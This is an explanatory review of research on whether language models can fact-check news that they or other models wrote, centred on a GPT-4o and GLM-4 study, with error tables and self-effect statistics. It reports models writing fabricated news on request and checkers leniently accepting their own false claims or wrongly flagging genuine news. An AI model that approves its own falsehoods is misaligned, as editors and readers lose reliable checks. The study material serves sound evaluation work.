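# Language models as fact-checkers of their own generated news: self-evaluation, cross-evaluation and what the error categories reveal

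## What self-evaluation and cross-evaluation of generated news are

Self-evaluation and cross-evaluation are two ways of using a language model to check the facts in news that a language model wrote. In self-evaluation, the model that wrote the article also judges whether it is true, while in cross-evaluation a different model judges it.

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) describe giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a one-line request for a news report about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. No such eruption had happened, but the model returned a fluent article with a dateline of 29 May 2024. It described an eruption near Worcester early that morning, with residents and scientists in "a state of disbelief and concern".

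Suppose someone pastes this article into a fresh session with GPT-4 and asks whether it is true, then does the same with a model from another company. GPT-4 made the story up, but unless the software around it stores old conversations, it has no record of doing so and lacks the advantage a human liar would have. Each model has only the text and what it retained from its own training. In self-evaluation, a model therefore uses the same stored knowledge to write the article and to judge it.

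A model could still recognise its own style, which would give it some advantage in self-evaluation. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared how well models detect machine-written text when they wrote it themselves and when another model of the same generation did. The newer group scored 52.3% on their own text and 54.8% on the others' text, measured by F1, which combines the share of machine-written texts a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. Some models did significantly worse on their own writing, and the paper found no consistent advantage either way. Recognising the author also does little to establish whether a report is accurate, because models write true reports too.

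### What a model can check from memory

Developers train a language model on a large collection of documents by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the text well. The weights retain some information about facts that recur in the collection. A model that checks news without outside help relies on that information and what it can infer from it, and can't look anything up in the documents themselves.

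How much a model can recall about a subject depends on how much text covered it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a different task, in which models had to name the person who wrote a text without searching the web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, but for less than 2% of texts by writers it rated as unknown. There is no obvious reason for facts in the news to behave differently, since coverage also varies widely, from thousands of pages about a major tennis final to perhaps one about a public meeting in a small town.

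The collection also has an end date, called the model's training cutoff, and the weights hold nothing about events after it. This is true of current models as well as old ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked five models from five companies about roughly 20 dated events of 2026, with search switched off. Every model answered "unknown" to every question. The five included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in the summer of 2026.

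The training cutoff affects the statements in the opening of the volcano story very differently. Two of them, that Worcester is in central Massachusetts and that people don't usually associate Massachusetts with volcanoes, have long been true and are well covered in any large model's training data. The third is that a volcano erupted near Worcester on the morning of 29 May 2024. A model whose training ended before then has no reports from that morning, but it can infer that an eruption is wildly improbable because Massachusetts has no active volcanoes. Whether it should then answer "false" or decline to answer depends partly on how cautious its developers made it.

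In another story from the same study, the basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoins the Los Angeles Lakers. Bryant died in 2020, and a model with that fact in its weights can reject the story outright, however recent the supposed comeback. No single old fact rules out the eruption as firmly, and nothing rules out the free rave in a park in Watertown, Massachusetts, that one of the study's local stories describes.

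Fact-checking usually means comparing a claim with a published source. Earlier test sets for machine-written text relied on such sources. FActScore, one of the best known, uses biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, so there is always a page to compare with. A report of a new event may have no such source. A true report may be the first, with nothing earlier to confirm it, and nobody will have published a denial of a false one because nobody else has heard of the event. A lack of other coverage is still useful evidence when the event is big enough. A real volcano near Worcester would be on news sites within an hour, but a rave might never make the local paper.

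Zhang and Stadie showed four models one news passage at a time, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. A separate model had written the fabricated articles, so all four were doing cross-evaluation. The checkers flagged between 92% and 100% of the fabricated articles, but they also flagged genuine news as fabricated, at rates from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. A checker with this pattern of results is mostly flagging events it doesn't recognize.

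The models could still distinguish invented passages from others to some extent. When the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was invented, they picked the right one 94% of the time. But an editor checking incoming stories can't give them that hint, because the editor doesn't know how many are invented.

### The terms of the comparison

The *generator* is the model that wrote the article or claim, and the *checker* is the model that judges whether it is true. In self-evaluation, the generator and checker are the same model, and in cross-evaluation they are different models. If GPT-4o and GLM-4 both write articles and each checks all of them, there are two self-evaluation pairings and two cross-evaluation pairings. Comparing self-evaluation with cross-evaluation requires all four, because one model may be a better checker or may write articles that are easier to check.

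A checker can judge a whole article at once or one statement at a time. A single verdict on a whole article is crude because it doesn't show which parts are false. The volcano story, for example, is a false report that contains true geography. Researchers therefore break articles into *atomic claims*, which are single checkable statements reworded to stand alone. "The eruption took place early this morning" can't be checked by itself, so the person extracting the claim adds the place and the date. Statements too vague to check are dropped, such as Yao and colleagues' example of a remark that a tennis player had a great match. The statement about the disbelief of the people of Worcester would presumably be dropped too.

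An *abstention*, which the study calls "No Assessment", is a response that gives no verdict. When GPT-4o or GLM-4 was asked to check a claim about the Watertown rave, which the story placed on 15 July 2024, it responded that an AI cannot provide information about real-time or future events and that the user should look at local listings. The prompt gave the date as 1 August 2024, so the party's stated date was already two weeks in the past. A model given today's date can work out whether an event is in the past or future, though it doesn't always do so. The date doesn't give it any information about what happened after its training data ends.

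*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. The model gives each candidate $i$ for the next word a score $z_i$, and the software picks the candidate with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches 0, the candidate with the highest score wins practically every time, and the same question gets practically the same answer. At $T = 1$ the other candidates get a real chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker is about to answer either "true" or "false" and that the score for "true" is higher by 1. At temperature 1 it will answer "true" about 73% of the time, at temperature 0.5 about 88%, and near 0 essentially always.

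A fact-checking verdict at temperature 1 is therefore partly a matter of chance. The usual remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Yao and colleagues asked once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 1. In the example above, a majority of five would come out as "true" about 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a single answer. But if a checker is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one, voting makes the wrong answer even more likely.

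*Retrieval* means giving the checker search results along with the claim. It is the obvious way to check claims about events after the model's training cutoff, since a search engine can return pages from yesterday. The checker must then decide whether a few snippets are relevant to the claim and whether to trust them, rather than recall a fact.

### The study of GPT-4o and GLM-4

In March 2025, Jiayi Yao, Haibo Sun and Nianwen Xue of Brandeis University published a study of whether language models can tell if the news stories they generate are true, and how well they catch the false claims inside them. They worried that anyone can now produce convincing false news with a one-line prompt, and that some websites already generate articles in bulk for advertising money. They had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, write about 90 articles from prompts with planted errors.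 Both models then checked the articles and 1,337 atomic claims from them. The study lists gpt-4o-20240806 and GLM-4-0520 as the versions used for checking. A third model, gpt-4-turbo-20240409, only checked whole articles. Each model gave more wrong verdicts on claims from its own articles than on claims from the other model's.

Many of the stories are dated 29 May 2024, more than two months before OpenAI released the August version of GPT-4o. If the researchers generated the stories around that date, an earlier version of GPT-4o wrote them and a later one checked them. This would still count as self-evaluation in the ordinary sense, because the two versions are closely related, but calling them "the same model" would be slightly imprecise.

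The planted errors are a more important feature. GPT-4 wrote about a volcano in Massachusetts because somebody asked it to, not because its weights held false information about the state, so a later check by the same model starts from sound information. If a model instead gets a date wrong because it learned the wrong date in training, a second session with that model is likely to rely on the same date and approve it, whereas another model might have the right one. The case for cross-evaluation is strongest for errors learned in training, but most of the false claims in this study probably came from the requests.

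*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) gives the best count of machine-written news in American newspapers. The study ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, which labelled 9.1% of them as AI-written, 5.2% entirely and 3.9% in part. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that 2.0% to 2.7% of items at three Turkish outlets were AI-rewritten in January 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages of all kinds, not only news, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

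Both of the study's main models are long out of date. Desai and colleagues list release dates of November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and August for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Besides having newer training data, current models can reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o did not do, and this helps them recall things they have only partly stored. When the same researchers raised Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum, its success at naming Reddit users it rated a little familiar rose from 8% to 38%, but barely changed for users it rated very familiar. On their test of whether a person or a machine supplied a text's ideas and its prose, GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time and the best current models about 91%. That test doesn't measure fact-checking, but given this much improvement, the 2024 error rates probably no longer hold.

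Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on 2026 models. The closest study is a side experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a paper mainly about reviewing software. In it, the model that wrote the news articles and other models checked 12 of them for factual errors, and the best reviewer was one of the other models. All 12 articles came from a single source, and the paper warns that the sample is small.

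## Building the test set and scoring the verdicts

To measure how often a checker is right, researchers need articles, a list of the claims in them, and a reliable record of which claims are true. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o or GLM-4 to write false articles. Each request contained an error in the event, the participants, the time or the place.

One of their examples concerns the Australian Open, the tennis tournament held in Melbourne each January. Jannik Sinner won the men's title in 2024. To plant an error, someone could ask for a report that another player won, or that the final took place in July or in Sydney. The model then supplies the rest, including details nobody asked for, such as the residents' disbelief in the volcano story.

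GPT-4o wrote 47 of the articles. The paper's text lists 44 articles by GLM-4, but its results table lists 45, so the total is 91 or 92. Each GLM-4 article accounts for about two percentage points of any rate calculated on that model's articles.

When researchers plant errors, they know the central claim is false because they made it up, so they don't have to check it against outside sources. But this method mostly produces what *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls over-commitment errors, where a model goes along with a falsehood in the request. It produces few knowledge errors, which come from the model itself.

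### Turning articles into claims

The researchers extracted and reworded the atomic claims by hand, 697 from GPT-4o's articles and 640 from GLM-4's, an average of 14 or 15 per article.

Rewording a sentence as a standalone claim can remove context that a checker needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense by itself, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and judge the claim false, although the original sentence was true.

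There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags contains two claims, one per state, but that one could also extract "California exists". Each trivial true claim lowers the share of false claims and is easy for the checker to judge correctly, which affects the scores. Extractors differ a lot in how many claims they produce. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 claims per article and Gemma-27b, a smaller model from Google, extracted 14.0.

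A working pipeline has to extract claims automatically. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how the extraction methods developed. FActScore's extractor was specific to biographies. SAFE works on other subjects and adds steps to resolve vague references and drop irrelevant claims, though the second step also removes many checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them, so it doesn't need a separate step to resolve vague references.

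Metropolitansky and Larson's own extractor, Claimify, takes one sentence at a time and makes three kinds of request to a language model:

1. The model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable and cuts out whatever isn't.
2. It looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" with no clear referent, and uses the context to resolve it. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
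3. It splits what remains into claims that stand alone, and puts any context it had to infer in square brackets.

The two researchers compared Claimify with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, which splits and rewords text in a single step. All four ran on GPT-4o and processed answers written by Microsoft Copilot. The last column below is the sum of two of the paper's published categories, using its results with Google Search.

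| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Claims whose verdict differed once missing context was restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

VeriScore almost never misstates the text but misses nearly half of the checkable details.

The last column is the most worrying because restoring the missing context changed the verdict for about one claim in eight. Some of those changes presumably arose because a longer query brings back different pages, so the figure probably overestimates bad rewording.

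People who check extracted claims against the original text mostly find them faithful. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated its source and 13 that needed more context. News seems to be somewhat harder. In *NewsScope* (Pandya, 2026), which used real news stories, the article supported 93.7% of the claims extracted by GPT-4o-mini and 89.4% of those extracted by a small model trained for the job. The typical errors were imprecise numbers, overstatement and causal claims that the article didn't make.

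Choosing which statements to extract is much less reliable. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) compared the claims that models extracted from full company filings with those that human annotators had marked. For every model, including GPT-6 Luna, fewer than 18% of the extracted claims matched. News should be easier, because a filing is far longer than a news story and the annotators wanted only certain claims from it. But choosing claims from a news story also requires judgement.

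### Deciding which claims are true

Yao and colleagues relied on human labels for the truth of each claim. A claim is easy to label when it follows directly from the planted error. Details the model added take more work to label because some of them are true.

Even experts can label claims poorly. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. The researchers then showed them cases where a model disagreed with the current label, along with the model's evidence, and after four rounds label accuracy rose to 90.9%. Those claims could take hours to check, so human labels are probably more reliable for a simpler text, such as a news story about a tennis final.

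In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts judge whether claims about politics and current events were true. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to judge the claims. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and reasonable people can differ about how much evidence "most" requires.

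The labels also depend on the rule for unverifiable claims. Wilde and colleagues told their raters to mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) used an automatic labeller that marks a claim unsupported whenever it finds no support in Wikipedia. The Watertown rave would probably be "true" under the first rule and "unsupported" under the second. A researcher who had invented the rave could label it false, which is another reason to use planted errors.

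### What a checker scores by always answering "false"

Every article in the study contains falsehoods, so a program that printed "false" without reading anything would score 100% on the articles. A high score from a real model could likewise reflect only a tendency to answer "false". Zhang and Stadie's checkers showed this tendency strongly, flagging much genuine news as fabricated.

The claims are only slightly more mixed. GPT-4o generated 697 claims, of which 532 are false, and GLM-4 generated 640, of which 537 are false. The program that always prints "false" would therefore be right on 76.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 83.9% of GLM-4's. This difference complicates the comparison of self-evaluation with cross-evaluation. If GPT-4o is biased towards "false" verdicts, it will tend to do better on GLM-4's claims than on its own, even if authorship makes no difference.

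Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, had the same problem with 84 misleading health claims, each of which cited a real scientific paper. GPT-5 judged 84.9% of them incorrect with no evidence, but only 74.6% with the full paper and detailed instructions. It may have memorized published fact-checks of these claims, or it may tend to judge health claims incorrect in general. A test set with no true claims can't distinguish these explanations, and Ghafoor and colleagues say they would need correctly supported claims to do so.

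Claims from the same article also aren't independent. If there was no eruption near Worcester, there was no ash cloud or evacuation either, and a checker that accepts the eruption will probably accept the rest. So 697 claims from 47 articles carry less information than 697 claims from separate stories would.

### Asking for a verdict and sorting the answers

Yao and colleagues gave the checker an article or a claim and asked whether it was true. They also tried prompts that included search results, but the counts below come from prompts without them.

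The wording of such a request can greatly change a model's verdicts, including how often it abstains. When Ghafoor and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full scientific paper with a short prompt, it answered "not enough information" 46.8% of the time. With detailed fact-checking instructions, that fell to 9.5%, and the share of claims it judged incorrect rose from 32.5% to 74.6%.

Yao and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories. The responses in this table are invented examples, and all of them reply to the claim that Kobe Bryant has rejoined the Lakers.

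| Category | Illustrative response |
|---|---|
| Correct without reasons | False. |
| Correct with right reasons | False. Bryant died in 2020. |
| Correct with wrong reasons | False. Bryant never played for the Lakers. |
| Wrong | True. Bryant has returned to the team. |
| No assessment | I can't provide information about recent events. |

A correct verdict with correct reasons is the most useful result for someone building a pipeline, because an editor can check the reasons in a minute. A bare "false" may be just as accurate, but the editor has to redo the work to find out. An abstention takes an editor's time but doesn't put an error into the newspaper, and many abstentions on one subject show where the checker needs outside information. Wrong verdicts are the harmful ones, and the builder needs to know whether they let false claims through or block true ones.

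Most scoring schemes count a correct verdict with wrong reasons as a success, but it should worry the builder. Bryant spent his whole career with the Lakers. A checker that relies on the false premise that he never played for them gets this claim right by luck, and will reject true claims about his championships. When about four claims in five are false, a checker with faulty information has many chances to be right by luck. The wrong explanation also does harm if someone copies it into a published correction.

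A model's reasons need careful judging because they can differ from an expert's and still be sound. Ghafoor and colleagues compared the models' arguments with those of human fact-checkers. Only 19.0% of GPT-5's arguments matched a human one, but after checking the others against the cited papers, the researchers accepted about 82% in total. They rejected the rest as unsupported by the paper or too weak to justify the verdict. The same three models that the study tested also judged relevance and sufficiency, so these acceptance rates may be too high.

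### The scoring formulas

Let $C$ be the number of correct verdicts, whatever the reasons, $W$ the number of wrong verdicts and $A$ the number of abstentions. The total number of claims is $N = C + W + A$. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+W}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{error rate among verdicts} = \frac{W}{C+W}$$

A checker can usually lower its error rate by abstaining whenever it is unsure, so neither number means much without the other.

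Two more rates separate the directions of error:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{false claims judged true}}{\text{all false claims}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{true claims judged false}}{\text{all true claims}}$$

Abstentions stay in the denominators here, so a checker that declines to answer can push both rates down.

When GPT-4o checked its own 697 claims at temperature 0, it gave 344 correct verdicts with right reasons or none, 5 correct verdicts with wrong reasons, 33 wrong verdicts and 315 abstentions. So $C = 349$, $W = 33$ and $A = 315$. The following figures are calculations from those counts:

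- Coverage is 382/697, or 54.8%.
- The error rate among verdicts is 33/382, or 8.6%. It rises to 9.9% if correct verdicts with wrong reasons count as errors.
- The share of all claims that GPT-4o judged correctly is 349/697, or 50.1%.

GPT-4o was right about half of its claims and in 91% of its verdicts, and either figure could truthfully be reported. If the 382 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 6% to 11%. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from one story tend to be true or false together.

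These four totals don't show how many of the 33 wrong verdicts concerned false claims, so they only set limits on the false acceptance and false rejection rates. If all 33 were false claims that GPT-4o accepted, its false acceptance rate would be 33/532, or 6.2%, and its false rejection rate would be zero. If all 33 were true claims that it rejected, its false rejection rate would be 33/165, or 20%, and its false acceptance rate would be zero. An editor would want to treat these two checkers very differently, although their error rates among verdicts are identical.

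Here is the same checker beside the program that always answers "false", again by calculation:

| Measure | GPT-4o on its own claims | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 54.8% | 100% |
| Error rate among verdicts | 8.6% | 23.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 0% to 6.2% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 0% to 20% | 100% |

GPT-4o looks much better on error rate, but the comparison isn't quite fair because GPT-4o chose which claims to answer. If the true claims were spread evenly, about 90 of the 382 it answered would be true, and always saying "false" would also give an error rate of 23.7% on those 382. But GPT-4o abstained on 315 claims. In the extreme and unlikely case that these included all 165 true claims, always saying "false" would have been right on every claim GPT-4o answered. Studies like this should report counts separately for true and false claims, as Wang and colleagues do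 when they score fact-checking systems.

### What a better test set needs

The test set most urgently needs true articles. The simplest way to get them would be to request articles in pairs, one reporting that Sinner won the 2024 Australian Open and the other naming a different winner. A checker that can identify the real winner will accept the first and reject the second, while one that rejects articles by default will reject both.

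A better test set would also include errors that nobody asked for, which are common in published news. Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that their detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were fabricated quotes, incorrect statistics and wrong dates, which can be much less conspicuous than errors written on request. These articles can't be used directly to compare self-evaluation with cross-evaluation, because the detector doesn't identify which model wrote them. Researchers could instead give each generator the same accurate documents, ask for a news story, and check it for mistakes.

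Finding enough false claims for a test set might take a long time. In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues asked four models with web search about politics and current events. The average share of false claims in an answer ranged from 0.85% for GPT-5.5 to 4.30% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to an automatic judge that tends to reject too many claims. At those rates, researchers would have to label about 12,000 to 59,000 claims to find 500 false ones, whereas Yao and colleagues found 1,069 false claims among only 1,337.

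A collection like that would also reverse the constant-answer problem, since a program that always answered "true" would be right at least 95% of the time. That mix of true and false claims is much closer to what a checker would face on ordinary news. For their own test of the judge, Wilde and colleagues raised the share of unsupported claims to 20%. Raising the share requires some advance idea of which claims are false, and if that idea comes from an automatic checker, the sample is likely to underrepresent the errors the checker misses.

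The test should use automatic extraction and report its error rate separately. A pipeline that extracts claims badly will give wrong answers about an article even if its checker is perfect, and a test on hand-written claims can't detect this. Researchers can measure the effect by scoring the same articles twice, once with the automatically extracted claims and once after a person has corrected them. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, did this for 120 passages. The researchers found problems in the claims extracted from 11 passages, mostly small changes of meaning or incomplete splitting. Correcting these by hand changed the scores by 0.07 on average for the affected passages, and by 0.006 across all 120.

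## Comparing verdicts on a model's own text and on another model's

Yao and colleagues compared the mistakes each model made when checking its own claims with those it made when checking the other model's. All counts below are for temperature 0. GPT-4o was wrong 33 times on its own claims and 9 times on GLM-4's. GLM-4 was wrong 15 times on its own claims and 12 times on GPT-4o's.

This comparison keeps the checker the same and changes the text. It can't show whether self-evaluation causes mistakes, because one set of claims may be harder to check than the other.

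### Why the text has to stay the same

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models find errors in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, so Gemini's result is probably due to errors that were hard to find rather than a weakness in self-evaluation.

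A difference in quality between texts can also hide a real bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) studied models that rate the quality of answers. In one of its simulations, a judge's rating is 0.8 times the quality of the text, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote it. If the judge's text and a rival's both have a quality of 0.5, they get ratings of 0.65 and 0.40, and the gap equals the bias. If the judge's text has a quality of only 0.2, it gets 0.41 against the rival's 0.40, and the ratings alone would not reveal the bias. If the judge's text has a quality of 0.8, it gets 0.89, and the gap is nearly twice the bias.

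Spiliopoulou and colleagues deal with this by adding human ratings to the calculation as an independent measure of quality. A simpler solution in fact-checking is to compare both checkers on the same claims.

### The four pairings

Yao and colleagues published the counts for this comparison. "Correct" below includes correct verdicts with wrong reasons. The error rates and the figures derived from them are calculated from those counts.

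| Claims written by | Checker | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Error rate among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 349 | 33 | 315 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 285 | 12 | 400 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 339 | 15 | 286 | 4.2% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 406 | 9 | 225 | 2.2% |

On both sets of claims, the model that wrote them misjudged them about twice as often as the other model did. This is better evidence against self-evaluation than the comparison Yao and colleagues highlighted, which shows practically no difference for GLM-4 (4.2% against 4.0%).

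Three things could affect each error rate: how good the checker is, how hard the text is, and whether the checker wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separates such effects with a simple additive model, which here becomes

$$e_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j]$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the error rate of checker $j$ on text by generator $i$, $\mu$ is a baseline, $a_i$ is the difficulty of the text and $b_j$ is the checker's general tendency to err. The last term adds $\gamma$, the *self effect*, only when generator and checker are the same model. With two models, the self effect is half the difference between the self-evaluation and cross-evaluation totals:

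$$\gamma = \frac{(8.6 + 4.2) - (4.0 + 2.2)}{2} = 3.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's claims are 3.1 points harder than GLM-4's, and GPT-4o is 1.3 points more error-prone as a checker. GPT-4o's 8.6% is so high because all three effects raise it. GLM-4's error rate is almost the same on both texts because, on its own text, the easier claims lower the rate by about as much as the self effect raises it.

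It isn't obvious why GPT-4o's claims are harder, since the planted errors were much the same in both sets of articles. For example, 30 of GPT-4o's articles and 28 of GLM-4's had an error in the event, and 17 of each had an error in the location. The difference in difficulty may come from the details each model added.

The additive model has a serious weakness when there are only two language models. It uses four unknowns to explain four error rates, so it always fits perfectly, and $\gamma$ includes anything peculiar to a particular pairing of writer and checker. If GPT-4o happened to be weak on a subject that came up mostly in its own articles, that weakness would be counted as a self effect.

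The result also depends heavily on how one scores correct verdicts with wrong reasons. GPT-4o gave 42 of these on GLM-4's claims, 40 of them on false claims. If they count as errors, GPT-4o's error rate on GLM-4's claims rises from 2.2% to 12.3%, and GLM-4's rate on the same claims rises to 11.0%. On GPT-4o's claims, the rates become 9.9% for GPT-4o and 8.4% for GLM-4. The self effect is then 0.1 points, so self-evaluation produced more wrong verdicts but not more verdicts that were either wrong or badly reasoned.

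### Abstentions

Whether a model is checking its own text has little effect on how often it abstains. GPT-4o abstained on 45% of its own claims, and GLM-4 abstained on 57% of them. On GLM-4's claims, GPT-4o abstained on 35% and GLM-4 on 45%. By the same calculation as before, GLM-4 abstains about 11 points more often than GPT-4o, and abstentions are about 11 points more frequent on GPT-4o's claims than on GLM-4's. Checking its own text lowers a model's abstention rate by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7 points either way even if every response is independent.

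Large differences between checkers are normal. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) gave five models the same 61,514 claims. Llama 3.1 8B returned no verdict on 10% of them, and Mixtral 8x7B on 37%.

These differences complicate the comparison of error rates. On GPT-4o's claims, GPT-4o gave 85 more verdicts than GLM-4, with 64 more correct and 21 more wrong. GLM-4 may have made fewer mistakes there only because it withheld a verdict more often. That can't explain the result on GLM-4's claims, where GPT-4o gave 61 more verdicts than GLM-4 and still made 6 fewer mistakes.

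A fair comparison would include only the claims on which both checkers gave a verdict. That requires each checker's verdicts claim by claim, but Yao and colleagues published only totals. They say the data are available on request.

### False acceptances and false rejections

Yao and colleagues also counted the errors separately for true and false claims.

| Claims written by | Checker | False acceptances | False rejections |
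|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (532 false, 165 true) | GPT-4o | 29 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (532 false, 165 true) | GLM-4 | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-4 (537 false, 103 true) | GLM-4 | 10 | 5 |
| GLM-4 (537 false, 103 true) | GPT-4o | 8 | 1 |

For GPT-4o on its own claims, this gives a false acceptance rate of 5.5% and a false rejection rate of 2.4%, replacing the wide limits calculated earlier from the totals. It also allows a fair comparison with the program that always answers "false". GPT-4o gave verdicts on 147 true claims and 235 false ones. The program would have been wrong on 38% of these claims, while GPT-4o was wrong on 8.6%.

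GPT-4o judged both false and true claims more accurately in GLM-4's articles than in its own. Its error rate on false claims was 12.3% in its own articles and 2.5% in GLM-4's. On true claims, the rates were 2.7% and 1.1%, respectively. So the larger share of false claims in GLM-4's articles doesn't explain the difference, either.

A model that is lenient towards its own text should accept more of its own false claims than another checker does, and reject fewer of its own true ones. GPT-4o accepted 21 more of its own false claims than GLM-4 did, but the two models wrongly rejected the same number of true claims.

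GLM-4 doesn't fit the pattern of leniency towards a model's own claims. Of its 6 extra errors on its own claims, 4 were false rejections, so if anything it rejected its own true claims too often. These numbers are tiny, and a split of 5 against 1 could easily be luck, but at most one of the two models was lenient towards its own text.

Models could plausibly differ in whether they fact-check their own text better than another model's. They differed in this way when recognising machine-written text in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, where four detectors, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, did significantly better on their own writing, while others did worse on theirs.

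GPT-4o's pattern is more dangerous for a newsroom, because false acceptances let errors through. Yao and colleagues give an example from their experiments, a claim that young pianists came to Warsaw for the International Chopin Piano Competition on 25 October 2021. The competition was over by then, but the checker called the claim accurate and repeated the date. The competition and the city were real, and a reader in a hurry would probably have accepted the claim too.

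### Verdicts on whole articles

The verdicts on whole articles include those of the third checker, GPT-4 Turbo. Every article contained something false, so every wrong verdict is a false acceptance.

| Articles written by | GPT-4o as checker | GPT-4 Turbo as checker | GLM-4 as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (47) | 9 wrong, 2 abstentions | 8 wrong, 10 abstentions | 8 wrong, 1 abstention |
| GLM-4 (45) | 2 wrong, 6 abstentions | 2 wrong, 6 abstentions | 10 wrong, 2 abstentions |

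GPT-4o was worse than GLM-4 at checking its own individual claims, while GLM-4 was worse than the other checkers at judging its own whole articles. GPT-4o accepted 29 of its own false claims, and GLM-4 accepted 8 of them, but on GPT-4o's whole articles GPT-4o did barely worse than the other two checkers. GLM-4 and GPT-4o accepted about the same number of GLM-4's false claims, but GLM-4 accepted 10 of its own articles while the other checkers accepted 2 each.

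GLM-4 abstained less often than the others on these articles, but that can't explain the whole difference. It gave four more verdicts than either of them, and even if all four were wrong, that would leave 6 mistakes against 2.

A model with a general tendency to believe its own text would probably show it with both claims and articles. The switch may have a reason, for example that sentences lose the model's style when researchers reword them as claims, but that would explain only GLM-4's results, since GPT-4o's change in the opposite direction.

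The results do not show that GPT-4 Turbo was lenient towards GPT-4o, a model from the same company. Its calculated error rate in judging GPT-4o's articles was 22%, compared with 20% for GPT-4o and 17% for GLM-4. Each model made only 8 or 9 mistakes, so these rates are indistinguishable.

### How strong the evidence is

The simplest significance test for the claims treats all the verdicts as independent. It uses odds, meaning wrong verdicts divided by correct ones, and compares the two self-evaluation pairings with the two cross-evaluation pairings:

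$$R = \frac{(33/349)\times(15/339)}{(12/285)\times(9/406)} \approx 4.5$$

If authorship made no difference, $R$ would be about 1, even if one checker were better or one text harder to check. The square root of $R$, 2.1, is the odds ratio for the self effect, so a model's odds of a wrong verdict roughly double when it checks its own text. The standard error of $\ln R$ is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the eight counts, or 0.55. Since $\ln R$ is 1.50, it is 2.7 standard errors from the no-effect value of zero ($p \approx 0.006$). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.6.

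Claims from one article tend to be true or false together, so the verdicts are probably not independent, and GPT-4o's 21 extra mistakes on its own text could all come from two articles. If the verdicts were independent, this difference would be respectable evidence.

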